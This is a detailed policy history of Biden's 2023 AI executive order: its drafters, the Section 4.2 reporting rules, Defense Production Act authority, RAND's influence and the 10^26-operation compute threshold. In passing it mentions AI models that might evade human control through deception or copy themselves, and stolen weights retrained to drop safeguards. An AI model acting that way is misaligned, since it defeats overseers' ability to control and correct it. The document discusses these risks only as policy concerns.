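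Obama also talked to technology executives and helped persuade them to let others test their models before release. The aides say he urged them to consider discrimination and whether people could trust the information they saw, as well as national security. This advice favored a broad order over one devoted mainly to weapons or loss of control. His own administration had published a report on the future of AI in 2016.

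Landers and Barr write that Obama "helped draft" the policy, but the aides they spoke to describe meetings and advice. Zients, the main named source on Obama's role, called his advice "critical" but did not attribute any provision to him. Obama probably reinforced decisions the White House was already inclined to make.

### What alarmed Biden

*Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023), an Associated Press article, quotes Reed as saying that Biden "was as impressed and alarmed as anyone" after seeing fake images of himself and hearing cloned voices. According to the article, the possibility of such fakes led Biden to prioritize labels and watermarks, which are signals placed in AI-generated content so that people or software can identify it. He also worried that older Americans would lose money to scam callers who sounded like their relatives.

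Reed told the same reporters that he and Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* during a weekend at Camp David. The villain is a rogue AI that sinks a submarine and kills its crew in the opening minutes. The film opened in July 2023, after the meetings with company chiefs and critics, and Reed said only that it gave Biden "plenty more to worry about".

The film is also the only example of AI escaping human control in Reed's two interviews or in Biden's speech at the signing. Biden spoke about hackers and about chemical, biological and nuclear risks. Reed told Politico that the White House worried about homemade biological weapons and was "just as worried about what scammers can do." These accounts explain why the president wanted an order and why it covered faked content, but not why its definition of a dual-use foundation model included models that might evade human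 control through deception.

### From the summer meetings to the Oval Office

Fortune reported that by 20 June, Zients's office was developing a set of federal actions and top officials were meeting two or three times a week. Buchanan became special adviser on AI that month and worked from the chief of staff's office. Reed chaired a regular AI meeting in the Roosevelt Room. Sullivan, Prabhakar and Lael Brainard, the president's chief economic adviser, usually attended.

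National security officials worried about how Russia, China and eventually terrorists might use AI, while economic officials feared that a patchwork of rules around the world would stifle American companies. Zients recalled Biden telling his staff that they couldn't "move at a normal government pace".

When the White House announced the company commitments on 21 July, it confirmed that it was developing an order. Zients told Axios (2023) that executive action wouldn't be enough, and that legislation would be needed to give the government authority over private companies and to make the measures last.

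At a Cabinet meeting that summer, members tried ChatGPT, and one asked whether it could make a biological weapon, which it couldn't. Politico's profile says Biden gave his Cabinet questions to study, including how patent law applies to AI-generated work and how the government should classify the power of new models.

At a House hearing on 14 September, Republicans questioned officials about how well they understood AI and how involved the president was, according to The Washington Times (2023). Biden discussed AI again at another Cabinet meeting in early October, saying it would affect every department's work. Landers and Barr report that the Commerce and Homeland Security Departments took the lead on national security recommendations.

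Biden and his aides reviewed the final order in the Oval Office on Thursday, 26 October. The meeting was scheduled for half an hour but lasted 70 minutes, in a week when Biden was also dealing with the war between Israel and Hamas and a mass shooting in Maine. An unnamed White House official told ABC News that Biden had been involved at every turn in the drafting. If so, he was more involved than presidents usually are. But the official had an obvious reason to say so, and the long meeting took place only four days before the signing, when there was little time for major changes.

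President Biden signed the order on 30 October, two days before Britain opened an international summit on AI safety. Vice President Harris, who was about to leave for the summit, said the administration wanted its actions at home to serve as a model abroad.

In the White House's *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order* (2023), Biden says that companies will have to "prove" their most powerful systems are safe before anyone can use them. The order itself required companies to report their test results, but it gave no agency the power to block a release.

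### What the Blueprint contributed to the text

At the signing, Vice President Harris traced the administration's work on AI back to the Blueprint. Prabhakar did the same two weeks later in a speech published with *The Future of AI Governance* (Cuéllar and Prabhakar, 2023). The order itself is better evidence of the Blueprint's influence. It required OMB to set minimum practices for federal agencies whose use of AI affects people's rights or safety, and it attributes several of those practices to the Blueprint and to a voluntary guide to managing AI risk that NIST had published in January 2023.

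The table's middle column lists the practices that most closely match the Blueprint's principles. The last column lists other tasks that fit those principles, although the order doesn't attribute these tasks to the Blueprint.

| Principle in the Blueprint | Agency practices the order attributes to the Blueprint and the NIST guide | Other related tasks in the order |
|---|---|---|
| Safe and effective systems | Monitor and evaluate AI systems in use | A safety program for AI in health care |
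| No algorithmic discrimination | Assess and reduce algorithmic discrimination | Guidance on tenant screening and on hiring by federal contractors; a report on AI in criminal justice |
| Data privacy | – | A review of personal data that agencies buy from brokers; guidelines for judging privacy techniques |
| Notice and explanation | Give notice of the use of AI | – |
| Human alternatives | Offer human consideration and remedies when a decision made with AI goes against someone | – |

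The labor provisions had strong supporters too. Biden ordered a study of AI's effects on the labor market and told the Labor Department to write principles for employers on matters such as using AI to monitor staff. Boak and O'Brien report significant pressure from unions and civil rights groups, which wanted the White House to deal with harms people were already experiencing. The American Civil Liberties Union was among the groups that met with officials. Center for Democracy and Technology head Alexandra Reeve Givens had told Politico in late summer that she and her allies were trying to keep the White House focused on bias. After Biden signed the order, she said she was "thrilled".

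The Blueprint also called for developers to test systems before deploying them and to allow independent evaluation, so a general interest in safety testing doesn't show whether someone came from the catastrophic-risk community. But the Blueprint did not propose that companies report to the government based on how much computing power they used, so that idea must have come from another source.

### Rival camps and "the same people"

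Political Wire's *The Politics of Biden's New AI Order* (2023) quotes Politico's view that the order's vast scale suggested an effort to "paper over" tension between rival AI factions in Washington. One faction wanted the government to focus on existing harms, such as biased hiring software, while the other worried more about future catastrophes. Each feared that the other would divert attention and resources from its concerns.

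Reed didn't really deny accommodating both sides. He said his job was "to lose sleep over both" and that he thought Biden agreed with both sides. Buchanan offered a similar defense in Popular Science's *Here’s what to know about President Biden’s sweeping AI executive order*, comparing AI policy to a decathlon in which the government can't choose its events. Prabhakar went further and stretched the word "catastrophe" to cover both sets of concerns. In her speech, she and Cuéllar included a cyberattack that does its damage in weeks, false information that erodes trust over years, and discrimination that limits people's lives over decades.

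This kind of compromise was easy because the order contained more than 100 tasks, so the drafters could give each group something without deciding whose problem was more important. The order's breadth is therefore poor evidence that either group had persuaded the other. Some critics were still unhappy. Albert Fox Cahn, who runs an anti-surveillance group, called many of the proposals "regulatory theater" and wanted bans on the worst uses of AI. Rob Atkinson, a former colleague of Reed's who leads a technology-friendly think tank, thought the White House was joining a panic.

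At the December 2024 CSIS event, Buchanan's interviewer passed on a panelist's complaint that the order and the Blueprint seemed to come from a different administration than the October 2024 memorandum on AI and national security. Buchanan said that the documents were consistent and that "it was written by the same people". In his view, the order made much of the Blueprint's broad vision more concrete. People sometimes cite his reply as an answer to Politico, but he was responding to the comparison with the memorandum.

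Taken literally, his claim about authorship doesn't fit the Blueprint. Buchanan himself credited Nelson and her team at OSTP with leading that work. Nelson left the government in February 2023, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had helped write the Blueprint, had also left by the time Biden signed the order. But Reed oversaw both documents, so the claim is partly true of senior management.

Buchanan also told the CSIS audience that the order contained "some national security, but not a ton". On the day of the signing, however, he had told Popular Science that the safety standards and the duty to notify the government about large-scale AI development were probably among the order's most significant actions.

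## 2023: how the reporting rules took shape

The notification duty that Buchanan singled out was in Section 4.2 of the order. The Commerce Department was to learn under this section which companies were training the most powerful models, where the largest computing clusters were, and which foreign customers were using American cloud services to train large models. Matheny and Alstott, who had left the White House for RAND, had publicly asked Congress for much of this, along with stricter rules that Biden didn't adopt.

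### Reports from developers

Commerce had 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to start requiring reports from any company that was developing a dual-use foundation model or "demonstrating an intent to develop" one. A company planning a very large training run therefore had to report before it had a model to test. The text in the Federal Register required it to describe its current or planned training and how it was protecting that work, physically and online, against sophisticated attackers. Someone who tampered with the training process could plant hidden flaws in the finished model.

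Once the company had trained the model, it had to report who owned the weights, who possessed them and how it was protecting them. Someone who steals the weights can run the model outside the developer's control and retrain it to ignore its safeguards.

The company also had to hand over the results of *red-teaming*, which is structured testing that tries to make an AI system fail or do harm. NIST was to write guidance for these tests, but it had 270 days to do so, about six months longer than Commerce had to start collecting reports. Until the guidance was ready, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on four subjects:

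- whether the model made it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons
- whether it could find flaws in software and develop ways to exploit them
- whether it could use software or tools to influence real or virtual events
- whether it could copy or spread itself

These provisions only required companies to report to the government. A company with weak security had to describe its security measures, but Section 4.2 didn't require it to improve them. The interim rule covered red-teaming "that the company has conducted", so a company that had never tested its model for biological risks had no results to report. Reporting could still have changed what companies did, since few executives would want to tell the Commerce Department that they hadn't tested for these risks.

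*The AI Executive Order*, a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, pointed out a mismatch between the order's definition of dual-use foundation models and its interim conditions for reporting on them. The definition depended partly on the dangerous things a model could do, but the conditions mentioned only computing power and, for some models, biological training data. The firm's lawyers thought the order probably treated any model meeting those conditions as a dual-use foundation model. That makes practical sense because the reporting duty began at the planning stage, before a model's capabilities could be tested.

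### Reports on clusters and foreign customers

The rule on computing clusters covered individuals and every kind of organization, as well as companies. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large enough cluster had to report its existence, location and computing power. They didn't have to say what they used it for or who their customers were.

A list of clusters would have helped Commerce check the developers' reports, since officials could have asked about a large cluster that no developer had reported using. Alstott told senators in September that oversight had to cover hardware and training as well as release. He warned that once a developer publishes a whole model online, it is essentially impossible to stop the model from spreading.

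Biden ordered Commerce to propose regulations for cloud providers. If a foreign company rented American computing power to train a large enough model, the provider would have to report the customer's identity and the training run to Commerce. If the customer went through a foreign reseller, the reseller would have to report to the American provider, which would pass the report on to Commerce. The provider would have to cut off any reseller that refused.

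Commerce had 180 days to propose a second set of regulations, which would require foreign resellers to verify their customers' identities. Resellers would have to keep records of customers' names, addresses, means of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and the IP addresses they logged in from. Commerce could exempt resellers that followed good security practices.

Cloud providers had no new duty until Commerce finished these regulations, whereas the order told the department to start requiring reports from developers within 90 days. The cloud rules were also worded differently, applying to models that could help with "malicious cyber-enabled activity", because Biden was relying on a national emergency over foreign hacking that President Obama had declared in 2015. But the interim compute threshold was the same as the general one for American developers, so officials were probably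 interested in the same powerful models in both cases, and described the danger as hacking because their legal authority required it. The wording of the cloud rules is therefore weak evidence of what their drafters feared most.

### Did the Defense Production Act reach this far?

Biden relied on the Defense Production Act to require reports from developers and cluster owners. The act is best known for its powers over supply, which let the president give defense orders priority and pay for more factories through loans and subsidies. Morrison Foerster's lawyers note that Congress has reauthorized the act 53 times, and that any use of its major powers has to serve the "national defense". That term has grown to include energy production, preparing for emergencies and protecting critical infrastructure.

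The drafters seem to have worded Section 4.2 to suit the Defense Production Act, a law about keeping up supplies. They gave the purpose of the reports as ensuring the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for national defense and critical infrastructure, which is an odd way to describe safety testing.

The act also gives the president broad power to collect information. It covers reports from anyone "as may be necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to administer the act, and information for studying whether American industry can support the national defense. Commerce had surveyed companies under this power for decades.

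Mehra (2025), writing for the Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank, argues in *Executive Orders on AI* that Biden stretched the law. Mehra accepts that the act's wording on information is broad but says that it only helps the president carry out the act's other purposes, which are to keep critical goods available. AI was not in short supply. Past presidents had mostly used the act for immediate needs, such as weapons, oil pipelines and ventilators, whereas Biden was trying to prevent harms that might never happen. Mehra also thinks that courts could have applied the *major questions doctrine*, under which they hesitate to find that Congress has given the executive branch a power of great economic or political significance unless Congress has clearly said so.

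The argument about purpose is serious, particularly for the red-teaming results, because it is hard to see how testing whether a model can copy itself helps the government buy anything. But Mehra supports the claim that Biden was addressing "generic societal harms" with passages from the order's opening sections, which introduce all eight policy areas and mention fraud, discrimination and labeling. The tests listed in Section 4.2 cover threats such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Mehra also says little about the power to study industry, and an inventory of the country's largest computing clusters and training projects looks much like such a study.

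Mehra thinks that courts would probably have deferred to President Trump if he had made AI companies disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. If so, whether a president can legally require such reports depends heavily on the reason he gives. Mehra's reading would also rule out Trump's order on meat plants and Biden's use of the act during the 2022 baby formula shortage, so Biden's AI order was not the first to test the law's limits. Trump revoked Biden's AI order before any court ruled on whether the reporting requirement was legal.

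### Matheny's testimony, March to June 2023

Matheny described an early version of the reporting rules to the Senate's homeland security committee on 8 March 2023. According to the transcript, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-25*, he suggested that the government treat the powerful hardware used for AI as critical infrastructure and consider requirements for tracking where that hardware goes "and what it is being used for". He also asked senators to think about a regulatory framework for AI, but he didn't say what should be in it.

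Two people closer to the other camp, Alexandra Reeve Givens and the Blueprint co-author Suresh Venkatasubramanian, testified alongside Matheny. Both wanted developers to test and document systems that affect people's lives, and Venkatasubramanian wanted independent scrutiny of the results. So by early March, people in both camps wanted AI companies to disclose more. Of the three, only Matheny proposed starting with the hardware.

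Six weeks later, Matheny (2023) was much more specific in *Artificial Intelligence*, his written testimony to a Senate Armed Services subcommittee on 19 April. He proposed that the government "use Defense Production Act authorities" to make companies report large computing clusters, training runs and trained models, and he gave an example threshold for each. He also wanted Defense Department contracts to require cloud providers to check every customer's identity before letting them train a large model, and to require AI developers to protect their models from theft.

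This is very close to what Biden signed six months later. Section 4.2 used the same law and required reports on computing clusters, training and the resulting models. Many people, including the organizers of the pause letter, wanted the government to track large AI projects in the spring of 2023, but using a Korean War statute to do it was a much less obvious idea. Still, White House lawyers could have thought of it without Matheny's help. Both Trump and Biden had used the act repeatedly during the pandemic, and officials who wanted to demand information from companies would have had few other options.

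On 22 June Matheny put the proposal to the House Science Committee. In *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he again asked for reports on clusters, training runs and trained models, but didn't name the Defense Production Act. He probably hadn't changed his mind about using the Act, since he told the committee he was listing actions within its jurisdiction, according to the hearing transcript (House Science Committee, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). He also extended his ideas about defense contracts to all federal contracts, and said American AI projects should assess risks before training a model and run safety tests before deploying it.

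Matheny made his case to the House mostly in commercial terms. He argued that safety standards had helped American aircraft and medicines win customers' trust, and that a major AI accident could set the industry back as nuclear accidents had set back nuclear power. He didn't mention extinction in his prepared remarks. A member of Congress could have agreed with all his recommendations without sharing the concern about extinction that had shaped much of Matheny's career.

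### Other people's proposals

Others wanted more than reports. In April 2023 Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, published a list of 12 tentative ideas for US policy. They included tracking advanced chips, requiring licenses for large clusters and for developing the most capable models, setting security and testing requirements, and creating a way to shut down large training runs quickly. In May, Sam Altman proposed to a Senate subcommittee that a new agency license the most capable AI systems and revoke the licenses of companies that broke safety standards. Microsoft endorsed licensing the same month.

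The order also drew on the companies' voluntary commitments from July, when they promised to red-team their models before release and protect unreleased weights. The testing and security measures they had to report under the order were therefore largely ones they had already agreed to take. The cloud provisions extended Trump's January 2021 order.

Many of the proposals overlapped, so RAND's contribution is easiest to see in the combination of clusters, training runs and models under the Defense Production Act. The July commitments are at least as good a source for the sections on red-teaming and the security of weights, where RAND's contribution is hardest to distinguish.

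### Alstott's six recommendations

Alstott testified on 19 September, about six weeks before the signing. The White House had been working on the order since at least July, so his testimony is unlikely to have introduced officials to these ideas. It is useful as a record of what a RAND specialist wanted during the drafting.

Senator Cruz later used it as evidence of RAND's influence. In a letter to Matheny dated 13 September 2024, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published, he wrote that the order "captures all six of the policy recommendations" in Alstott's testimony. He cited the two documents in a footnote but didn't compare them point by point. The table makes that comparison and splits up recommendations that contain more than one demand.

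| What Alstott recommended | What the order did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reports to the government on large computing clusters | Made owners report each cluster's existence, location and computing power | Adopted |
| 1. Adequate cybersecurity at those clusters | Put no security duty on cluster owners | Absent |
| 1. Identity checks on anyone running a very large computation there | Told Commerce to propose rules on foreign customers of US cloud providers | Weakened |
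| 2. Mandatory security to stop theft or leaks of powerful models | Made developers describe their security, with no minimum standard | Weakened |
| 3. Independent assessments before and during training and before release | Made developers report red-teaming results | Weakened |
| 3. Holding back models that are not safe enough | Gave no agency this power | Absent |
| 4. A safe harbor in which companies and government can share safety problems | Created no general safe harbor | Absent |
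| 5. Identity checks by suppliers of gene synthesis services and machines | Set up screening standards and tied them to federal research funding | Weakened |
| 6. Mandatory screening of synthetic genetic material for dangerous sequences | Relied on the same standards and funding conditions | Weakened |

Of these nine demands, the order adopted one as Alstott made it, weakened five and left out three. Cruz's claim is true only in a loose sense. The order dealt with the subjects of five of the six recommendations, but it had no safe harbor. It did set up an AI advisory board at the Department of Homeland Security that could advise on responding to incidents, but the board offered companies no legal protection for admitting to problems. Mehra notes that the Defense Production Act lets companies make voluntary agreements that antitrust law would normally forbid. Biden could perhaps have used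 that power to help AI companies share information about safety problems, but Section 4.2 doesn't mention it.

The order differed most from Alstott's third recommendation, which he compared to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches. An independent body would judge whether a model, or its spread, threatened national security, and a developer might have to keep working on an unsafe model until the problems were fixed. Under the order, a developer sent in whatever test results it had and could then release the model. Until NIST issued guidance, the developer also chose its own testers. The order intervened much less than Alstott had proposed, and treating the two as equivalent overstates RAND's success.

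### Why licensing was left out

Under a licensing system, a company needs the government's permission to train or release a model. Alstott didn't use the word "licensing" in his testimony, but a power to hold back unsafe models would have had much the same effect. The order includes neither and doesn't explain why, so the reasons have to be inferred from the law and from what people in Washington were saying at the time.

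Licensing AI under the Defense Production Act would have been legally difficult. The Act's power to require reports doesn't include a power to refuse permission, and its other tools mainly help the government get more of something. Dewey Murdick, then head of CSET, told the House Science Committee in June that to license AI software, Congress would probably have to update agencies' existing powers and possibly create a new agency. Zients also conceded in July that legislation was needed.

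Licensing also had critics who favored other kinds of oversight. At the same hearing Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, distinguished licensing from registration, which would require developers to identify themselves but not to get approval. She doubted that Congress knew enough to design a licensing system for technology that its creators didn't fully understand. She thought registration might let third parties audit the models. Rumman Chowdhury, a researcher on responsible AI at Harvard, worried that heavy licensing would stop students from experimenting, although she thought it might make sense for products that affected large numbers of people. The order's reporting rules ended up close to the registration Lofgren described, but they didn't provide for outside auditors.

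Another witness, the investor Shahin Farshchi, complained that Google, Amazon and Microsoft already dominated the computing power that AI startups needed. Others made a similar argument against licensing, that smaller competitors might struggle to meet the conditions for a license if the largest companies helped write them. Altman's support for licensing did little to ease this suspicion.

Legal limits don't fully explain why the order had so few binding safety rules. At the June hearing, Matheny had described another way to require safety tests, one that didn't need a new statute. Most large models run on computers owned by companies that also sell cloud services to the government, so a federal contract could require those companies to insist on tests for every large model trained on their machines, including models unrelated to government work. He compared this to the rules protecting human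 research subjects, which institutions that receive federal money sometimes have to apply to their outside partners too. The drafters of Section 4.2 didn't take this approach, though a contract condition that broad might well have ended up in court.

### What RAND did

Less is known about how much of the order RAND wrote than about what its staff wanted. According to the Washington Examiner, Matheny told colleagues at an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had informed "a key executive action expected from the White House next week".

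Politico went further in December 2023. According to Cruz's letter, it reported that Alstott and other RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in Section 4. The letter also says that a RAND spokesperson described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz called this an attempt to minimize RAND's role, and wrote that Matheny had "openly admitted" that RAND helped with the drafting. But Matheny was speaking at an internal meeting, and in the words the Examiner quotes, he spoke of analyses informing the order, which is a weaker claim than helping to draft it.

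The two accounts may not differ much. A recommendation to the White House often comes with suggested wording, which one person could call a draft and another an early recommendation. Comparing RAND's wording with the final text would settle the matter, but Cruz produced no draft. He asked Matheny to explain RAND's role in detail and to name everyone there who had advised the government on the order. If Alstott's drafts resembled his testimony, other officials removed or softened most of the binding parts. Alstott may instead have known what the law allowed and sent the White House something milder than what he later told the Senate he wanted.

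Sella Nevo, who ran a RAND center on biological threats and emerging technologies, gave the fullest defense in an interview with VentureBeat that December. He said that advising policymakers is "literally what we do" at RAND, but that neither he nor his center had been directly involved in the order or known about it. The center had just published a report on securing model weights, and he pointed out that the order's provisions on weights had appeared in the voluntary commitments months before the report.

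Nevo's argument from timing is convincing with regard to the report. It doesn't rule out influence by others at RAND over the security provisions, because Matheny had asked for measures against the theft of large models in April, three months before the companies made their commitments. Nevo was also speaking for his own center, and Politico's claims were about Alstott and others.

His broader point about RAND's job is fair. RAND runs four research centers for the federal government, and giving officials advice, sometimes in the form of text, is a normal part of that work. But officials and the public expect RAND, unlike an open lobbyist, to be neutral, so they would reasonably want to know who was paying for its work on AI.

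### Open Philanthropy's money and the charge of undue influence

Open Philanthropy gave RAND two grants in 2023. The larger was $10.5 million in October, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023), a grant record from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. Matheny could spend it as he chose, and he used it for a training program in technology policy, RAND's graduate school, a center for research on China, and a fund for research on emerging technology and security. Cruz put the year's total at $16 million, which implies that the April grant was about $5.5 million.

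Open Philanthropy says that Muehlhauser, who had published the list of policy ideas in April, recommended the October gift. The foundation gave another $2.5 million the next year. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research 2024* (2024) explains that the foundation was impressed by Matheny's earlier work at IARPA, at CSET and in the White House.

As with CSET, the foundation's money more plausibly affected which experts were available to advise officials than bought a policy. The October gift came too late to pay for most of the drafting, and Matheny had told the Senate about tracking AI hardware in early March, before either gift. A gift that the head of an organization can spend freely is also unusually useful for building a new field.

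Nevo told VentureBeat that such overlap was hard to avoid. Until recently, he said, effective altruists had been one of the main groups working on AI safety and security, so anyone with long experience in the field had probably dealt with them. This explains why the White House would find many of its advisers in one community, but it doesn't address the complaint that people with other priorities, such as bias or misinformation, had no equally large donor to train their experts.

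Cruz made two other accusations, and the evidence for them is weaker. He claimed that Section 4 was part of a plan to control speech. The order's definition of red-teaming does mention "harmful or discriminatory outputs", so NIST's guidance could have led companies to report on what their models said. But until that guidance came out, companies had to report on four subjects that had little to do with political opinions. He also called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, but its money came mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna.

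Cruz's criticism of Matheny's ties to Anthropic was better founded. In 2023 Matheny was one of five members of the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which had the power to choose some of the company's directors. VentureBeat reported that the members had no financial stake in Anthropic and that Matheny's term would end on 31 December 2023, so Cruz was probably out of date when he described him as a member in September 2024. The reporting duties would have taken up Anthropic's time and given it no obvious advantage over its rivals, so self-dealing is an unlikely explanation for them. But Matheny still had a conflict of interest, because his staff advised the White House on rules for AI companies in the same year that he helped govern one, and officials needed to know this when they weighed RAND's advice.

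## 2023: how the threshold of 10^26 operations was set

The executive order required companies to tell the Commerce Department if they planned to train a model with more than 10^26 operations. They usually didn't have to report smaller training runs. The order includes no reason for the threshold, and nobody who drafted it appears to have said publicly who chose it. But several people proposed thresholds in the months before the signing, and some of their figures are much closer to the order's than others.

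### The idea of watching compute

Researchers were measuring training compute long before anyone proposed regulating it. In 2018 OpenAI published *AI and Compute*, which found that the amount used in the largest training runs had been doubling every few months. Jaime Sevilla and colleagues compiled a longer record in 2022. Heim and Koessler (2024) report in *Training Compute Thresholds* that training compute doubled about every two years until around 2010 and about every six months after that, or roughly fourfold each year. Such records made it possible to compare the sizes of two models and estimate when developers would reach the next power of ten in training compute.

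In 2021 Jess Whittlestone, a Cambridge researcher, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*. They wanted governments to build their own capacity to measure what AI systems could do and how they affected society, a broader idea than a legal threshold.

Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, came closer to one in March 2023 with *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, which described how inspectors could enforce rules on large training runs. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights, developers would keep training records that inspectors could check against the snapshots, and authorities would track chip sales so that nobody could secretly build up a large stock.

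Before the order, few people had written about using compute thresholds in regulation. Heim and Koessler, who worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, cite only four works that suggested them, two of which date from after the order. The White House already believed that compute mattered, and Buchanan and his colleagues had acted on that belief in the chip controls. But those controls applied to hardware, and a threshold for finished or planned models was a different legal tool.

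The fullest early case for a compute threshold is in an appendix to a July 2023 paper by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues. *Frontier AI Regulation* called for rules for models that might be dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Such rules would have to apply before there was a model to test. A developer already knows its planned compute at that stage, because it has to reserve the chips and budget for it.

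Anderljung and colleagues listed other advantages of a compute threshold. It is simple and objective, and because compute is expensive, anyone who crosses it can probably afford to comply. Heim and Koessler later added that a developer can't easily evade it, since using less compute with the same methods generally produces a weaker model. Outsiders can also check how much compute was used without seeing trade secrets. Cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour, so their records show roughly how much computing a customer has done.

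Both papers acknowledged that compute is only a rough guide to danger, and Heim and Koessler concluded that a threshold should be used only to identify which models deserve a closer look. Anderljung and colleagues also noticed a loophole in which someone could publish a model just below the threshold and someone else could train it further until the combined compute exceeded it.

### The figures proposed in 2023

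| Date | Source | Training compute | Computing clusters | What the training figure would trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 April | Matheny, to the Senate | More than 10^27 "bit operations" | More than 1,000 AI chips | Reports to the government |
| 22 June | Matheny, to the House | More than 10^26 operations | No separate figure in his spoken testimony | Reports to the government |
| July, revised in November | Anderljung and colleagues | 10^26 operations, as an example | – | Possible coverage by safety rules |
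| 19 September | Alstott, to the Senate | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10,000 advanced AI chips | Mandatory security and independent assessments |
| 30 October | The order | More than 10^26 operations | 10^20 operations per second | Reports to the government |

These witnesses and authors all offered their figures as examples. Matheny told the House committee that companies should report very large clusters, training runs and models, "such as those involving over 10 to the 26th operations." Alstott wrote that the threshold "could be" 10^26 and attached much heavier duties to it than Biden's order did.

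Anderljung and colleagues suggested two ways to use a threshold of 10^26 operations. A regulator could presume that any general-purpose model above it might be dangerous, or exempt every model below it so that universities and small companies would know the rules didn't apply to them. The exemption is easier to defend when nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model takes, because it requires only that models below the threshold are unlikely to be dangerous.

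It is unclear whether the paper's July text contained the 10^26 figure, because the paper was revised on 7 November 2023, a week after the order was signed. But the passage with the figure doesn't mention the order, which would be a strange omission if the number came from it. In any case, Matheny had already used 10^26 in June.

### Matheny's change of units

Matheny's figure seems to fall by a factor of ten between April and June, probably mostly because the units changed.

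Computers store numbers as strings of bits, each a 0 or a 1, and in 2023 developers mostly trained large models with numbers 16 bits long. The October 2022 chip controls had measured a chip's performance by multiplying its operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. Matheny didn't define "bit operations" in his April testimony, but he had worked in the White House while officials were preparing those controls, so he may well have meant the same kind of product. On that assumption, his April figure converts as follows:

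10^27 bit operations ÷ 16 bits per operation ≈ 6 × 10^25 operations

This is a reconstruction, and the result depends on the length of the numbers. With 8-bit numbers, which newer chips can use for training, it is about 1.25 × 10^26. The June figure lies between the two results, so Matheny had probably rounded his proposal and put it in more familiar units. Engineers sometimes count bit operations by multiplying the lengths of the two numbers involved, which would put the April threshold below 10^25, low enough to include GPT-4. But someone who had just worked on the chip controls seems less likely to have meant this.

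The order counts "integer or floating-point operations" regardless of their bit length. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic would therefore leave a company's total unchanged, although it would halve a total measured in bit operations. The order's measure is easier to apply, and it prevents companies from getting under the threshold by using lower-precision arithmetic.

### Just above GPT-4

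OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, puts 10^26 at roughly five times what GPT-4 used, which implies about 2 × 10^25 operations. That fits Alstott's description of his threshold as several times larger than any system yet made. When Biden signed the order, Understanding AI's *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained* found no released model that had passed 10^26.

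If the computation used to train the largest models grew fourfold a year, it would go from GPT-4's level to 10^26 operations in about 14 months. A threshold of 10^25 would have covered GPT-4 immediately, while 10^27 was about 50 times GPT-4's level and would have taken nearly three years to reach on the same trend. The order's threshold therefore exempted the models people were already using and covered roughly the next generation.

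Heim and Koessler explain why a regulator might want this. Models larger than any before them are the most likely to have abilities that nobody has seen, and the government may want to hear about them first. The law journal article gives the example of GPT-3, whose smaller versions scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic before scores jumped at around 2 × 10^22 operations. Some researchers think such jumps come mostly from strict scoring, which gives no credit for a nearly correct answer. This may not matter much to a regulator, because nearly correct instructions for making a weapon are also very different from correct ones.

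The drafters set the threshold above existing models, which suggests they were thinking more about future dangers than current ones. The harms described in the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* came from software already in use, much of it far smaller than those models, and a threshold of 10^26 would have covered none of it. The choice was also convenient for companies, which didn't have to report on products they had already released. Understanding AI pointed out that the companies most likely to cross the threshold first had already promised in July to test their models.

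The 10^26 threshold was provisional. The order required the Commerce Department to set its own technical conditions and update them regularly, in consultation with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. It didn't specify whether the threshold should rise or fall.

Anderljung and colleagues suggested lowering the threshold automatically as algorithms improved, since the same compute would produce more capable models each year. They compared this to adjusting sums of money for inflation. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) instead assumes that the threshold will rise so that it affects only a few of the most advanced systems. Lowering the threshold is meant to keep the level of danger constant, while raising it is meant to limit the number of companies affected. A regulator that cared mainly about catastrophe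 would have reason to prefer lowering it, unless experience showed that models of that size were safe.

### What 10^26 operations would buy

A model with a trillion weights, trained on 17 trillion word-pieces, would just cross the threshold under the rule of thumb for language models:

6 × 10^12 × (1.7 × 10^13) ≈ 1.02 × 10^26 operations

Those proportions are realistic, since DeepMind's 2022 research suggested training on about 20 word-pieces for each weight. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and was trained on about 300 billion word-pieces, which took roughly 3 × 10^23 operations. The order's threshold was more than 300 times that.

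A threshold based on the number of parameters would have been much less selective. In April, Matheny had suggested requiring reports on models with more than 100 billion parameters, which GPT-3 had already exceeded in 2020. The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model mentions "at least tens of billions of parameters", but a model that small would hardly ever have reached 10^26 operations. A model with 50 billion parameters would have had to be trained on about 330 trillion word-pieces to reach it. Meta trained Llama 2, released in July 2023, on two trillion.

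Jack Clark, in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, worked out what a training run at the threshold would cost. He started with Nvidia's H100 chip, which can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations per second with 8-bit numbers. He assumed that developers would get 40 percent of that speed in practice and pay $2 an hour for each chip:

- 2 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 8 × 10^14 useful operations per second
- 8 × 10^14 × 3,600 seconds ≈ 2.9 × 10^18 operations per chip-hour
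- 10^26 ÷ (2.9 × 10^18) ≈ 35 million chip-hours
- 35 million chip-hours × $2 ≈ $69 million

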